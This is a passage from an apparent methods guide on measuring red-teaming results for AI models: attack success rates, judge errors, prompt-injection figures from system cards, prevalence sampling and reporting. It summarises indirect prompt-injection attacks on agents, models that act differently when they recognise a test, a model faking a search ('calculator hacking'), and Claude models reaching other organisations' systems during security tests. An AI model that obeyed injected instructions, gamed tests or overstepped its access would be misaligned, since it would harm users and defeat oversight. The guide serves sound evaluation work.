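There is evidence that judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. The attack method can also affect a judge's accuracy, because some methods produce garbled replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

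The correction works poorly when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% gives an ASR of 3%. The corrected rate is 1.1% if the FPR is 2%, but zero if the FPR is 3%. A team that hand-checked 100 harmless replies and found two false alarms would have a 95% interval for the FPR of 0.6% to 7.0%, which is too wide to tell these cases apart. In such cases, it is better for a person to check every reply that the judge marks as harmful, along with a sample of the rest.

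False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 100 tries for about 63% of goals, even against a system that never failed. The formula above covers only a single try, so a team shouldn't use it to correct an at-least-once rate.

### Test prompts that are not harmful

A high ASR can also come from the test prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts were counted as successes on the first try without any attack. Some ask for things that those policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading, such as tips for using adult dating apps.

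Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed. Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could answer yes without doing anything forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for two OpenAI models and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban, but the prompts don't support that conclusion.

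Harmless prompts in a test set can also make the less safe system look safer. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains 70 harmful ones and 30 harmless ones. One assistant complies with five of the harmful prompts and all 30 harmless ones, for an ASR of 35%. Another complies with ten harmful prompts but refuses 20 of the harmless ones, for an ASR of 20%. The second assistant looks safer, although it complies with twice as many harmful prompts and is less useful. A specialist should therefore check each prompt against the policy before the test begins, and the team should report results on harmless prompts separately, as a test of needless refusals.

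Comparisons between kinds of harm can also mislead. If an assistant fails on 30% of prompts about medicines and 10% of prompts about claims, the prompts about medicines may have been easier to exploit. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real use, because the rates would then describe how often the assistant fails in real use.

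### When several tries share one goal

Tries at one goal aren't independent, as the rewordings of A-1187 showed, so they give less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several people from one household. With *G* goals and *m* tries at each, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent tries:

*Gm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

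The *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, measures how alike the results of tries at the same goal are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different goals, and 1 if all the tries at a given goal have the same result.

Suppose the invented insurer's team runs 40 goals ten times each on build 14 and gets 60 harmful replies, or 15% of 400. If the tries were independent, the 95% interval would be about 15% ± 3.5 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 400 tries give only as much information as about 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ± 6.7 points. Even an unlimited number of tries at these 40 goals would give only as much information as 40/0.3, or about 133, independent tries. The team would learn more about the general rate by writing new goals than by repeating these.

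A simpler method, which needs no estimate of *ρ*, is to calculate a rate for each goal and base the interval on how much those rates differ. When successes fall on only a few goals, it is safest to count the goals that were broken. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios. In one setup, 11 of the 2,800 tries (0.39%) succeeded. Treating the tries as independent gives an interval of 0.2% to 0.7%, but all 11 successes were in one scenario, so that interval would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know about a new scenario. Counting scenarios instead, one out of 14 gives an interval of 1% to 31% for the share that the attacker can break.

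With an extra safeguard switched on, the attack success rate in this setup rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic explains that the increase was one more success in 2,800 tries, which can't be distinguished from noise. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the safeguard had made the model less safe.

### Reading the tables in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards are good material for practice because their tables on indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads) report more than one kind of success rate. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives these results for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The models used extended thinking (they wrote out their reasoning before acting) and had no added safeguards.

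| Model | One try | At least one success in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |

The newer model resisted a single attack better, but the test showed no difference against an attacker with 200 tries. The relevant column depends on the product. An attacker who can send an agent only one email before a filter blocks the sender is closer to the one-try case than an attacker who can test attacks all day. Anthropic expects lower attack success rates in real use because its attacker was tuned against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and the agent could always find the hidden instructions.

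The strength of the attacker matters even more. Anthropic had replaced an earlier attacker on this test because its success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was 0%. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the old attacker's success rate was 0.29% with one try and 7.14% with 200, while the new attacker's was 20.0% and 85.7%. As Kaur notes, a success rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method together, and changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

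Readers of a system card can easily miss that two attack success rates may come from different attackers. The technology news site VentureBeat contrasted the 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 in coding tasks with the 17.8% in computer use, and described the latter as the "same attack" in a different setting. But Anthropic describes using a stronger attacker only for the computer-use test. With the older attacker, the success rate in computer use against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was also 0%, so the difference may be due more to the attacker than to the setting.

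The Opus 5 card allows a broader comparison. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 tries each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 tries each) | Web browser (129 scenarios, 10 tries each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.54%; 1 | 3.70%; 11 |
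| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 | 7.14%; 7 | 31.5%; 81 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 | 2.25%; 4 | 0.93%; 9 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 | 0.82%; 4 | 29.7%; 71 |

The rates can be compared within a column, and in each column Opus 5 did better against these attacks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The models can't be ranked in a single order of safety, though, because Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and far worse in the browser. Rates can't be compared across a row because the scenarios, attacks and number of tries differ between columns.

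Even the comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is weaker in the coding column, because the attacker learned on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, the attacks suited it better than they suited Opus 5, which explains part of Opus 5's advantage.

The share of successful tries and the number of scenarios broken can also change in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard for Mythos 5 in coding, the share of successful tries fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. The fall amounts to about three fewer successes in 8,000 tries. Neither change is good evidence that the safeguard helped or did harm.

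Comparisons between developers need more care. Anthropic also tested models from several companies on a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes, Anthropic and other developers. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% with 15. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% and 20.0% of the time. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference can't explain Opus 5's lower rates. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because attackers had targeted that model in the contest that supplied the attacks.

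The figures show how often these attacks succeed in up to 15 tries. They don't show what would happen with 1,000 tries or with new attacks designed for Opus 5. The security researcher Bruce Schneier draws a similarly limited conclusion in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). He writes that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

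Old figures can change when a developer corrects its grading or reports a different part of a test. The 63% for Opus 4.5 at 100 tries became 16.5% in the Opus 4.6 card. By then Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic was reporting only indirect attacks. The thinking settings may have differed too. Comparing the old 63% with the 14.8% for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking would greatly overstate the improvement, because the like-for-like figures are 16.5% and 14.8%.

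People who repeat a rate can also leave out the conditions under which it was measured. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 94.3% as the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would compromise a model from Nvidia, according to Gray Swan's public tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 94.3% as an attack success rate, without mentioning the 15 attacks. A model that failed on as few as 17% of single attacks could have a 94.3% chance of failing at least once in 15.

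Some developers publish a different kind of number. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for attacks OpenAI already knew about. Subtracting the score from 100% would give something that looks like an ASR, but it couldn't be compared with a rate from attackers who adapt to the model.

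### A fair test before and after a change

ASR is most useful when a team changes one thing and keeps the rest of the test the same. Anthropic's browser test comes close to this. It ran Opus 4.8 with extended thinking on 129 scenarios, with ten tries at each, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Switching on a set of safeguards called auto mode cut the share of tries that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.08%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 81 to one. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop. An attacker who studied auto mode might still get past it, and Anthropic warns that good results on fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

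No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Counting each scenario once gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate. Treating all 1,290 tries as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%, which the test can't support.

The invented insurer can run the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale. Its team takes the 40 goals from build 14 and gives testers ten tries at each on build 16. The testers write new messages for both builds, because reusing the ones they developed against build 14 would give build 16 an unfair advantage. They have the same time limit and written instructions for both builds, since instructions alone can change how often attacks succeed. Half the testers start with build 14 and half with build 16, so that practice doesn't favour either build. The nurse doesn't know which build produced a reply.

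| | Build 16 achieved | Build 16 not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build 14 achieved** | 7 goals | 11 goals | 18 |
| **Build 14 not achieved** | 2 goals | 20 goals | 22 |
| **Total** | 9 | 31 | 40 |

Testers achieved 18 of the 40 goals (45%) at least once on build 14, and nine (22.5%) on build 16. The separate 95% intervals (31% to 60% and 12% to 38%) overlap, but that alone does not make the result inconclusive. Because the goals were the same on both builds, a more sensitive test can use only the 13 goals whose result changed. Of these, 11 were achieved only on build 14 and two only on build 16. If the builds were equally safe, each of the 13 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that build 16 resists these attacks better.

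The two goals that testers achieved only on build 16 are worth examining. They may be due to chance, or the change that fixed 11 problems may have created two new ones, which the overall rate would not show.

A fair comparison sometimes needs different prompts. If the developer has trained the new model on the test prompts, the old test no longer measures the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French speakers need separate test material but the definition of toxic speech should be the same for both.

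A test can't rank systems if nearly all of them pass or nearly all of them fail. Anthropic stopped reporting one benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A team that wants to detect improvement should choose attack goals and a number of tries for which attacks on the current system succeed only some of the time.

### What to publish with a rate

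A reader needs these details to judge what an ASR can be compared with. The entries are for build 16 in the invented test.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rate, with counts | 9 of 40 goals achieved at least once in ten tries (22.5%); 20 of 400 tries harmful (5%) |
| Interval and method | 12% to 38% of goals; 95% Wilson interval, counting goals |
| Target system | Build 16, with the model's dated version; all filters on; test copy of the website |
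| Goals | 40, on cover, claims and medicines; a nurse and a claims manager checked each against the policy |
| Attackers and budget | Eight testers; ten conversations per goal, ten minutes each; instructions on file |
| Origin of the attacks | New messages for each build |
| Success rule and judge | Medium or high potential for harm; one nurse, who didn't know the build |
| Check on the judge | A physician judged all 20 harmful replies again, and 100 of the others |
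| Missing results | Six conversations lost their connection, and testers repeated them |

The interval doesn't cover the team's choice of goals, so the description of how the team chose them matters as much as the statistics.

It also helps to publish, or at least keep, the result of every try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to answer their questions. With one row per try, another team can often convert a rate to a smaller number of tries. If *c* of *K* tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that *k* of them picked at random include at least one success is:

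1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of ten tries at a goal succeeded, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 50%. Averaging these chances over all the goals gives the five-try rate. The conversion assumes that the tries are interchangeable, as they are when software sends the same prompt repeatedly. It doesn't work for a tester who learns from each failure, because her tenth try is better than her first.

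## Measuring how common a harm is after red teaming has found it

A red team's yield doesn't measure how common a harm is, because testers send inputs that members may rarely send. But once the red team has found that the invented insurer's assistant can tell a member to stop taking a prescribed medicine (finding F-07), the insurer knows what to look for and can use other methods to measure how often this happens.

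| Route | What the team judges | What it estimates | Possible before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable test set | Replies to a fixed set of hard prompts | Change between versions | Yes |
| Random sample of real use | Conversations that members had | Prevalence in the period sampled | No |
| Simulation or forecast | A new version's replies to old or artificial inputs | Prevalence, or the worst case, after launch | Yes |

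### Deciding what to count

The nurse who judges the conversations needs a narrower rule than "unsafe medical advice". The insurer counts a conversation if the assistant advises a member to stop taking a prescribed medicine, whether or not it also mentions a doctor. The insurer counts advice to skip doses separately. If it later merged the two counts, the measured prevalence would rise even if the assistant hadn't changed. The rule covers advice rather than injuries because the logs don't show which members followed the advice.

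The rate depends on the denominator. The insurer roughly estimated that F-07 occurred in 12% of conversations about stopping a medicine, and in 6 per 100,000 of all conversations. The 12% is more useful to an engineer, but an executive who expects a million conversations a year needs the rate across all conversations, which implies about 60 cases.

The rate also depends on the unit. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies and each member holds five conversations a year. The same 60 cases amount to 0.6 per 100,000 replies, 6 per 100,000 conversations and, if nobody gets the advice twice, 30 per 100,000 members. A figure for the share of members affected also needs a stated period, because more members will have encountered the harm after a year than after a week.

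OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how far apart the units can be:

| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans (the message figure also counts implicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

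These figures count users who may be in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. OpenAI reported only relative improvements in the replies, such as an estimated 65% fall in the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult conversations about mental health. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many users got a bad reply.

### Test sets grown from red-team prompts

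A test set is a fixed collection of prompts that a team runs on each new version, using the same judge and rule. Ahmad and colleagues recommend building such sets from red-team data, because rerunning them costs much less than a human campaign. OpenAI's automated tests of DALL-E 3 began with red-team data, though they covered only selected kinds of harm. A finding can also show that a new kind of test is needed. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, OpenAI began testing whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

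For F-07, the insurer starts with the nine successful messages and the later rewordings. A language model writes several hundred variations with other medicines, ages and spellings. A pharmacist then removes any in which stopping the medicine would be the right advice, such as those describing a severe allergic reaction. When the team adds harder questions later, it should run the old and new sets once on the same build, so that nobody mistakes a higher failure rate caused by the new questions for a decline in the assistant.

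The failure rate on such a set of hard prompts doesn't measure how common the failure is in real use, and it can exaggerate an improvement. On OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, an update to GPT-5 cut the share of failing replies from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%. The estimated fall in real use was 65%. For emotional reliance, the estimated fall was 94% on the test and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the two were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in real use.

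Sometimes a test set misses a change or gets its direction wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a recent test set made of users' prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave. They compared the results with failure rates in ChatGPT conversations, as labelled by an AI judge:

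| Harm and change of model | Failures on the test set | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

For hate, the test results showed the correct direction of change but overstated its size. For sexual content, the test results improved while results in real use got worse. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in real use. The extremism prompts were too easy to reveal a more than fivefold increase in failures in real use.

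Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Those tests included exam questions and coding tasks, which are easy to spot, so test messages that sound like an insurer's members might be harder to recognise.

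### Random samples of real use

Reviewing a random sample of real conversations gives a direct estimate of how common a harm is. Social media companies have long sampled content in a similar way. Meta, for example, estimates what share of content views on Facebook and Instagram showed something that broke its rules. It counts views rather than posts because a harmful post may reach a million people or nobody. Reviewers label a sample of views, and Meta publishes the result as a 95% range. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

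For the rarest violations, Meta finds too few cases to give a range and publishes only an upper limit. The invented insurer has the same difficulty, since F-07, at 6 per 100,000, is more than ten times rarer than nudity on Facebook. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no case 94% of the time. If *p* is the prevalence, the sample size *n* that gives a 95% chance of at least one case is:

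*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 50,000

Finding one case is much easier than estimating the rate well:

| Aim, if the true rate is 6 per 100,000 | Conversations to judge | Time, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| A 6% chance of seeing a case | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| A 95% chance of seeing a case | 50,000 | 833 hours |
| An estimate within about 50% of the true rate | 256,000 | 4,270 hours |
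| An estimate within about 20% | 1.6 million | 26,700 hours |

The insurer couldn't collect enough conversations for the last row in a year, because its members have only a million. Even 50,000 conversations give an imprecise estimate. The nurse would find three cases on average, and finding three gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 17.5 cases per 100,000 conversations.

The method works much better for common harms. If the assistant gives a wrong appeal deadline (finding F-03) in 1% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten cases, and finding exactly ten would give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The insurer can therefore use a modest random sample for F-03 but needs another design for F-07.

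### Why most flags are false alarms

Since nobody wants to read 50,000 conversations, the insurer might use a *classifier*, software that sorts conversations into harmful and safe. Suppose its true positive rate, or *sensitivity*, is 90%, and its *specificity*, the share of safe conversations that it passes, is 99%. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 5.4 of the six harmful ones on average. It would also flag 1% of the 99,994 safe ones, or about 1,000. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, would be:

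5.4 / (5.4 + 1,000) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one flag in 186 would be right. If the insurer reported the share of flagged conversations as the prevalence, its figure would be 1%, nearly 170 times too high. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one in about 18,500 safe conversations.

Correcting for a judge's errors works even less well here than for rare attack successes. If the false positive rate is 1.00% but the team believes it is 0.99%, the corrected prevalence is 17 per 100,000 instead of 6. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the team would have to check about 3.8 million safe conversations by hand.

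OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty with its figures on distress, and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations. OpenAI published no error rates or intervals with its estimates and warned that they might change significantly, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Human ratings are also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the model's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

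### Stratified sampling

A poor classifier can still help reviewers choose which conversations to check. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides conversations into groups, or strata, samples the risky groups more heavily, and then weights each result to correct for the imbalance. The team can weight these results, but not a red team's messages, because it sets the odds of selecting each conversation.

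The invented insurer applies this to one quarter's 250,000 conversations. Fifteen of them contain the F-07 advice, but the team doesn't know that number. The insurer uses the classifier's flags and a search for words such as "tablet", "dose" and the names of medicines. The nurse doesn't know which group a conversation came from.

| Group | Conversations | Judged | Harmful | Each stands for | Estimated cases |
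|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 2,500 | 2,500 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Not flagged, but mentions a medicine | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 237,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 237.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **250,000** | **6,000** | **15** | | **18** |

After 100 hours of reading, the estimate is 18 cases in 250,000, or 7.2 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 6,000 would have contained no cases about 70% of the time.

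The nurse read every flagged conversation, so sampling error affects only the estimates for the other groups. The single case found in the second group is consistent with a total of one to 19 cases there. This gives a 95% interval of 15 to 33 cases across all groups, or about 6 to 13 per 100,000.

That interval assumes that the third group contains no cases, which a sample of 1,000 can't establish. One harmful conversation in that sample would represent 237.5 cases and raise the estimate to about 102 per 100,000. The team has to rely on the argument that the assistant is very unlikely to tell someone to stop a medicine unless one of them mentions it. The team can test its word search on the red team's successful attempts and add words if the search misses any, such as one where a tester got the bad advice by asking about "the thing my cardiologist gave me".

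Pinterest uses a more refined version every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a safety model. A language model labels the selected items, and Pinterest divides each result by the item's chance of selection. An inaccurate risk score makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, because the score doesn't affect whether an item counts as harmful. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples weighted only by views.

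Pinterest staff regularly check the language model's labels against people's, and Dobi and colleagues report that the model performs about as well as human reviewers. They prefer to monitor the model's error rates rather than correct the published figure for them. This keeps the figure simple but leaves any steady bias in the labels uncorrected.

### Missing conversations and changing measurements

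Privacy rules limit which conversations a team can read. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Meta's figures exclude private messages. People who withhold their conversations may well discuss more sensitive matters. Suppose the invented insurer cannot read 30% of its conversations, and F-07 occurs in 18 per 100,000 of those instead of 6. The overall rate is then 9.6 per 100,000, but a perfect measurement of the readable conversations would give 6. The insurer should publish the share of conversations that were eligible for sampling, so that readers know how much was left out.

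Complaints are better for discovering harms than for counting them, so they don't fill this gap. Dobi and colleagues note that users don't report many harms, in some cases because they were looking for the content. On Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. A member who stops her blood thinner on the assistant's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

Prevalence can also change without any change to the system. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the rise to world events. Similarly, news of a drug recall could prompt many more of the insurer's members to ask about stopping a medicine.

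A change in the measurement can look like a change in the harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase only because the company had improved its measurement. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes further increases in several categories largely to changes in reviewer training and in the review process. These explanations may be accurate, but they are also convenient for a company whose figures have got worse. A team can test such an explanation by having its newly trained reviewers judge some of last quarter's conversations again. Different verdicts on the same conversations would show that the measurement has changed.

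### Forecasting before launch

Before a new model is released, there is no real use to sample, so Williams and colleagues simulate it. They draw random conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI judge labels the replies, and the share it labels as harmful is the forecast for the rate after launch. Once the model has launched, the researchers apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the two rates.

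They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The success rates given earlier, 92% for replayed conversations and 54% for the standard tests (Challenging Prompts), come from only 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts in seven. When small changes are included, the lead is much narrower, at 20 of 27 against 16.

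For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. However, it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. A team most needs a forecast for those categories, but it can't know in advance which they will be.

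The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between their test software and the real product, which they say they have since addressed.

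The results call for caution, partly because the researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release but improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards, though before seeing the results. Chance could more easily explain the original forecasts' advantage over the Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13). The same judge also labelled the simulated and real replies, so if it missed some kind of harm, both rates would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate.

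Assistants that use tools are harder to simulate. If a new version looks up a different claim from the one in the old log, the log has no result to return. In a test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model make up the tools' results, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool results. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the rate was 11.6%.

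People without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of failure rates for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, which the old chats seldom involve, than for other failures. A general collection like this would probably be a poor substitute for the questions people ask a health insurer.

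A simulation can also miss a failure too rare to appear in its sample. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures by extrapolation. They measure the probability that each question produces the harmful output, even when it is tiny, and study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows. If this highest probability is 10⁻*ᵏ*, *k* tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of questions increases tenfold.

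Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces harmful advice once in 10,000 runs (*k* = 4), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 runs (*k* = 3). With ten times as many questions, *k* has fallen by a quarter. The method would predict the same proportional fall for each further tenfold increase, giving *k* = 2.25 for the riskiest of 10,000 questions, or 0.6% of runs, and *k* ≈ 1.7 for the riskiest of 100,000, or 2%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

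The study used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the riskiest misuse question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. A language model wrote the questions to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. Because the small and large sets came from the same source, the study doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are when users start asking different questions. The method mainly forecasts how risky the worst questions will be, so an insurer would still need to know how often members ask them.

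Measuring tiny probabilities normally takes many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number with *importance sampling*, which makes harmful outputs more likely during the test and corrects for this when calculating the probability. For most of the prompts tested, 1,000 such runs gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

Before its first launch, the invented insurer has no chat logs to replay, but it has messages that members sent to its claims office through the website. With members' permission, it could remove their names, send a random sample of the messages to the assistant and have the nurse judge the replies. Members may write differently to a chatbot than to staff, so the next step is a pilot with a random group of members. A pilot of 5,000 conversations would have about a 74% chance of containing no case of F-07, but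 it should contain about 50 wrong appeal deadlines. The insurer could also replay the pilot conversations when it tests the next build.

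## Writing the report for the people who decide

The product owner at the invented health insurer has to decide whether to open the assistant to members next month, and she will read very little of the red team's log. The team needs to write a short report that she can act on and that an auditor can trace back to the recorded attempts.

### The parts of the report

In its guide to red teaming, Microsoft suggests sending stakeholders a short report at regular intervals. The report should list the top issues, link to the raw data, preview the next round of testing, acknowledge the red teamers and add any other relevant information. This is enough for people who follow the testing from week to week. Someone who sees only one report before a launch needs more, and the table lists the parts of that fuller report in the order she needs them.

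| Part | On Microsoft's list? | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed, with a date | No | Tells the reader why she is reading |
| Scope and exact system | No, though the guide separately asks teams to name the endpoints | Shows whether the results apply to the product that will launch |
| Method and effort | No | Shows how hard people looked |
| Main findings, with severity and reproduction rate | Yes, as "top identified issues" | Separates grave faults from minor ones, and steady faults from occasional ones |
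| What the team did not test | No | Stops readers from taking silence for safety |
| Fixes and their status | No | Shows which risks remain |
| Next round | Yes | Says when better evidence will arrive |
| Link to the raw data | Yes | Lets an auditor check the report |
| Thanks to the testers | Yes | Gives credit, and shows whose expertise the results reflect |

Companies often don't report how much effort went into their red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found that organisers usually disclosed what crowdsourced testing had cost but not what expert testing had. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether 12 findings took three weeks or an afternoon.

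The part on what the team did not test is the easiest to skip, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good reason to include it. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The statement "we found three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts we searched" would have stayed true after the fourth was found, unlike "there were three incidents".

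Information can also be missing because someone withheld it. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a way for company boards to test the assumptions behind an AI strategy. Under this method, missing or withheld evidence is graded "unknown" and counts as a finding. If the invented insurer's outside developer won't disclose which version of its filter was running, the report should record the refusal.

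Janssen's rule about editing is also worth adopting. Managers may correct factual errors, but they may not delete, soften or rewrite findings, and they respond in a separate document. The board then records its decision (approve, approve with conditions, defer, ask for a redesign or reject) and which events would reopen it. Janssen designed this for strategy rather than for chat assistants, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it across organisations. But a report is less useful to executives if the product owner can edit it before they see it.

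### Checking the draft against a question bank

A team that has worked on a system for weeks will forget to write down things that seem obvious to it. The 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues includes a bank of questions about what a team should settle before red teaming, during it and afterwards. It works well as a check on a draft. These are some of the gaps it exposes in the invented insurer's first version:

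| Question, in short | What the draft lacks | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a broad range, or assess one risk? | Any statement of the aim | "To find a broad range of weaknesses" |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A threshold | "Executives set no threshold before testing" |
| What blind spots might the testers have? | Anything beyond their job titles | "No tester has a long-term illness" |
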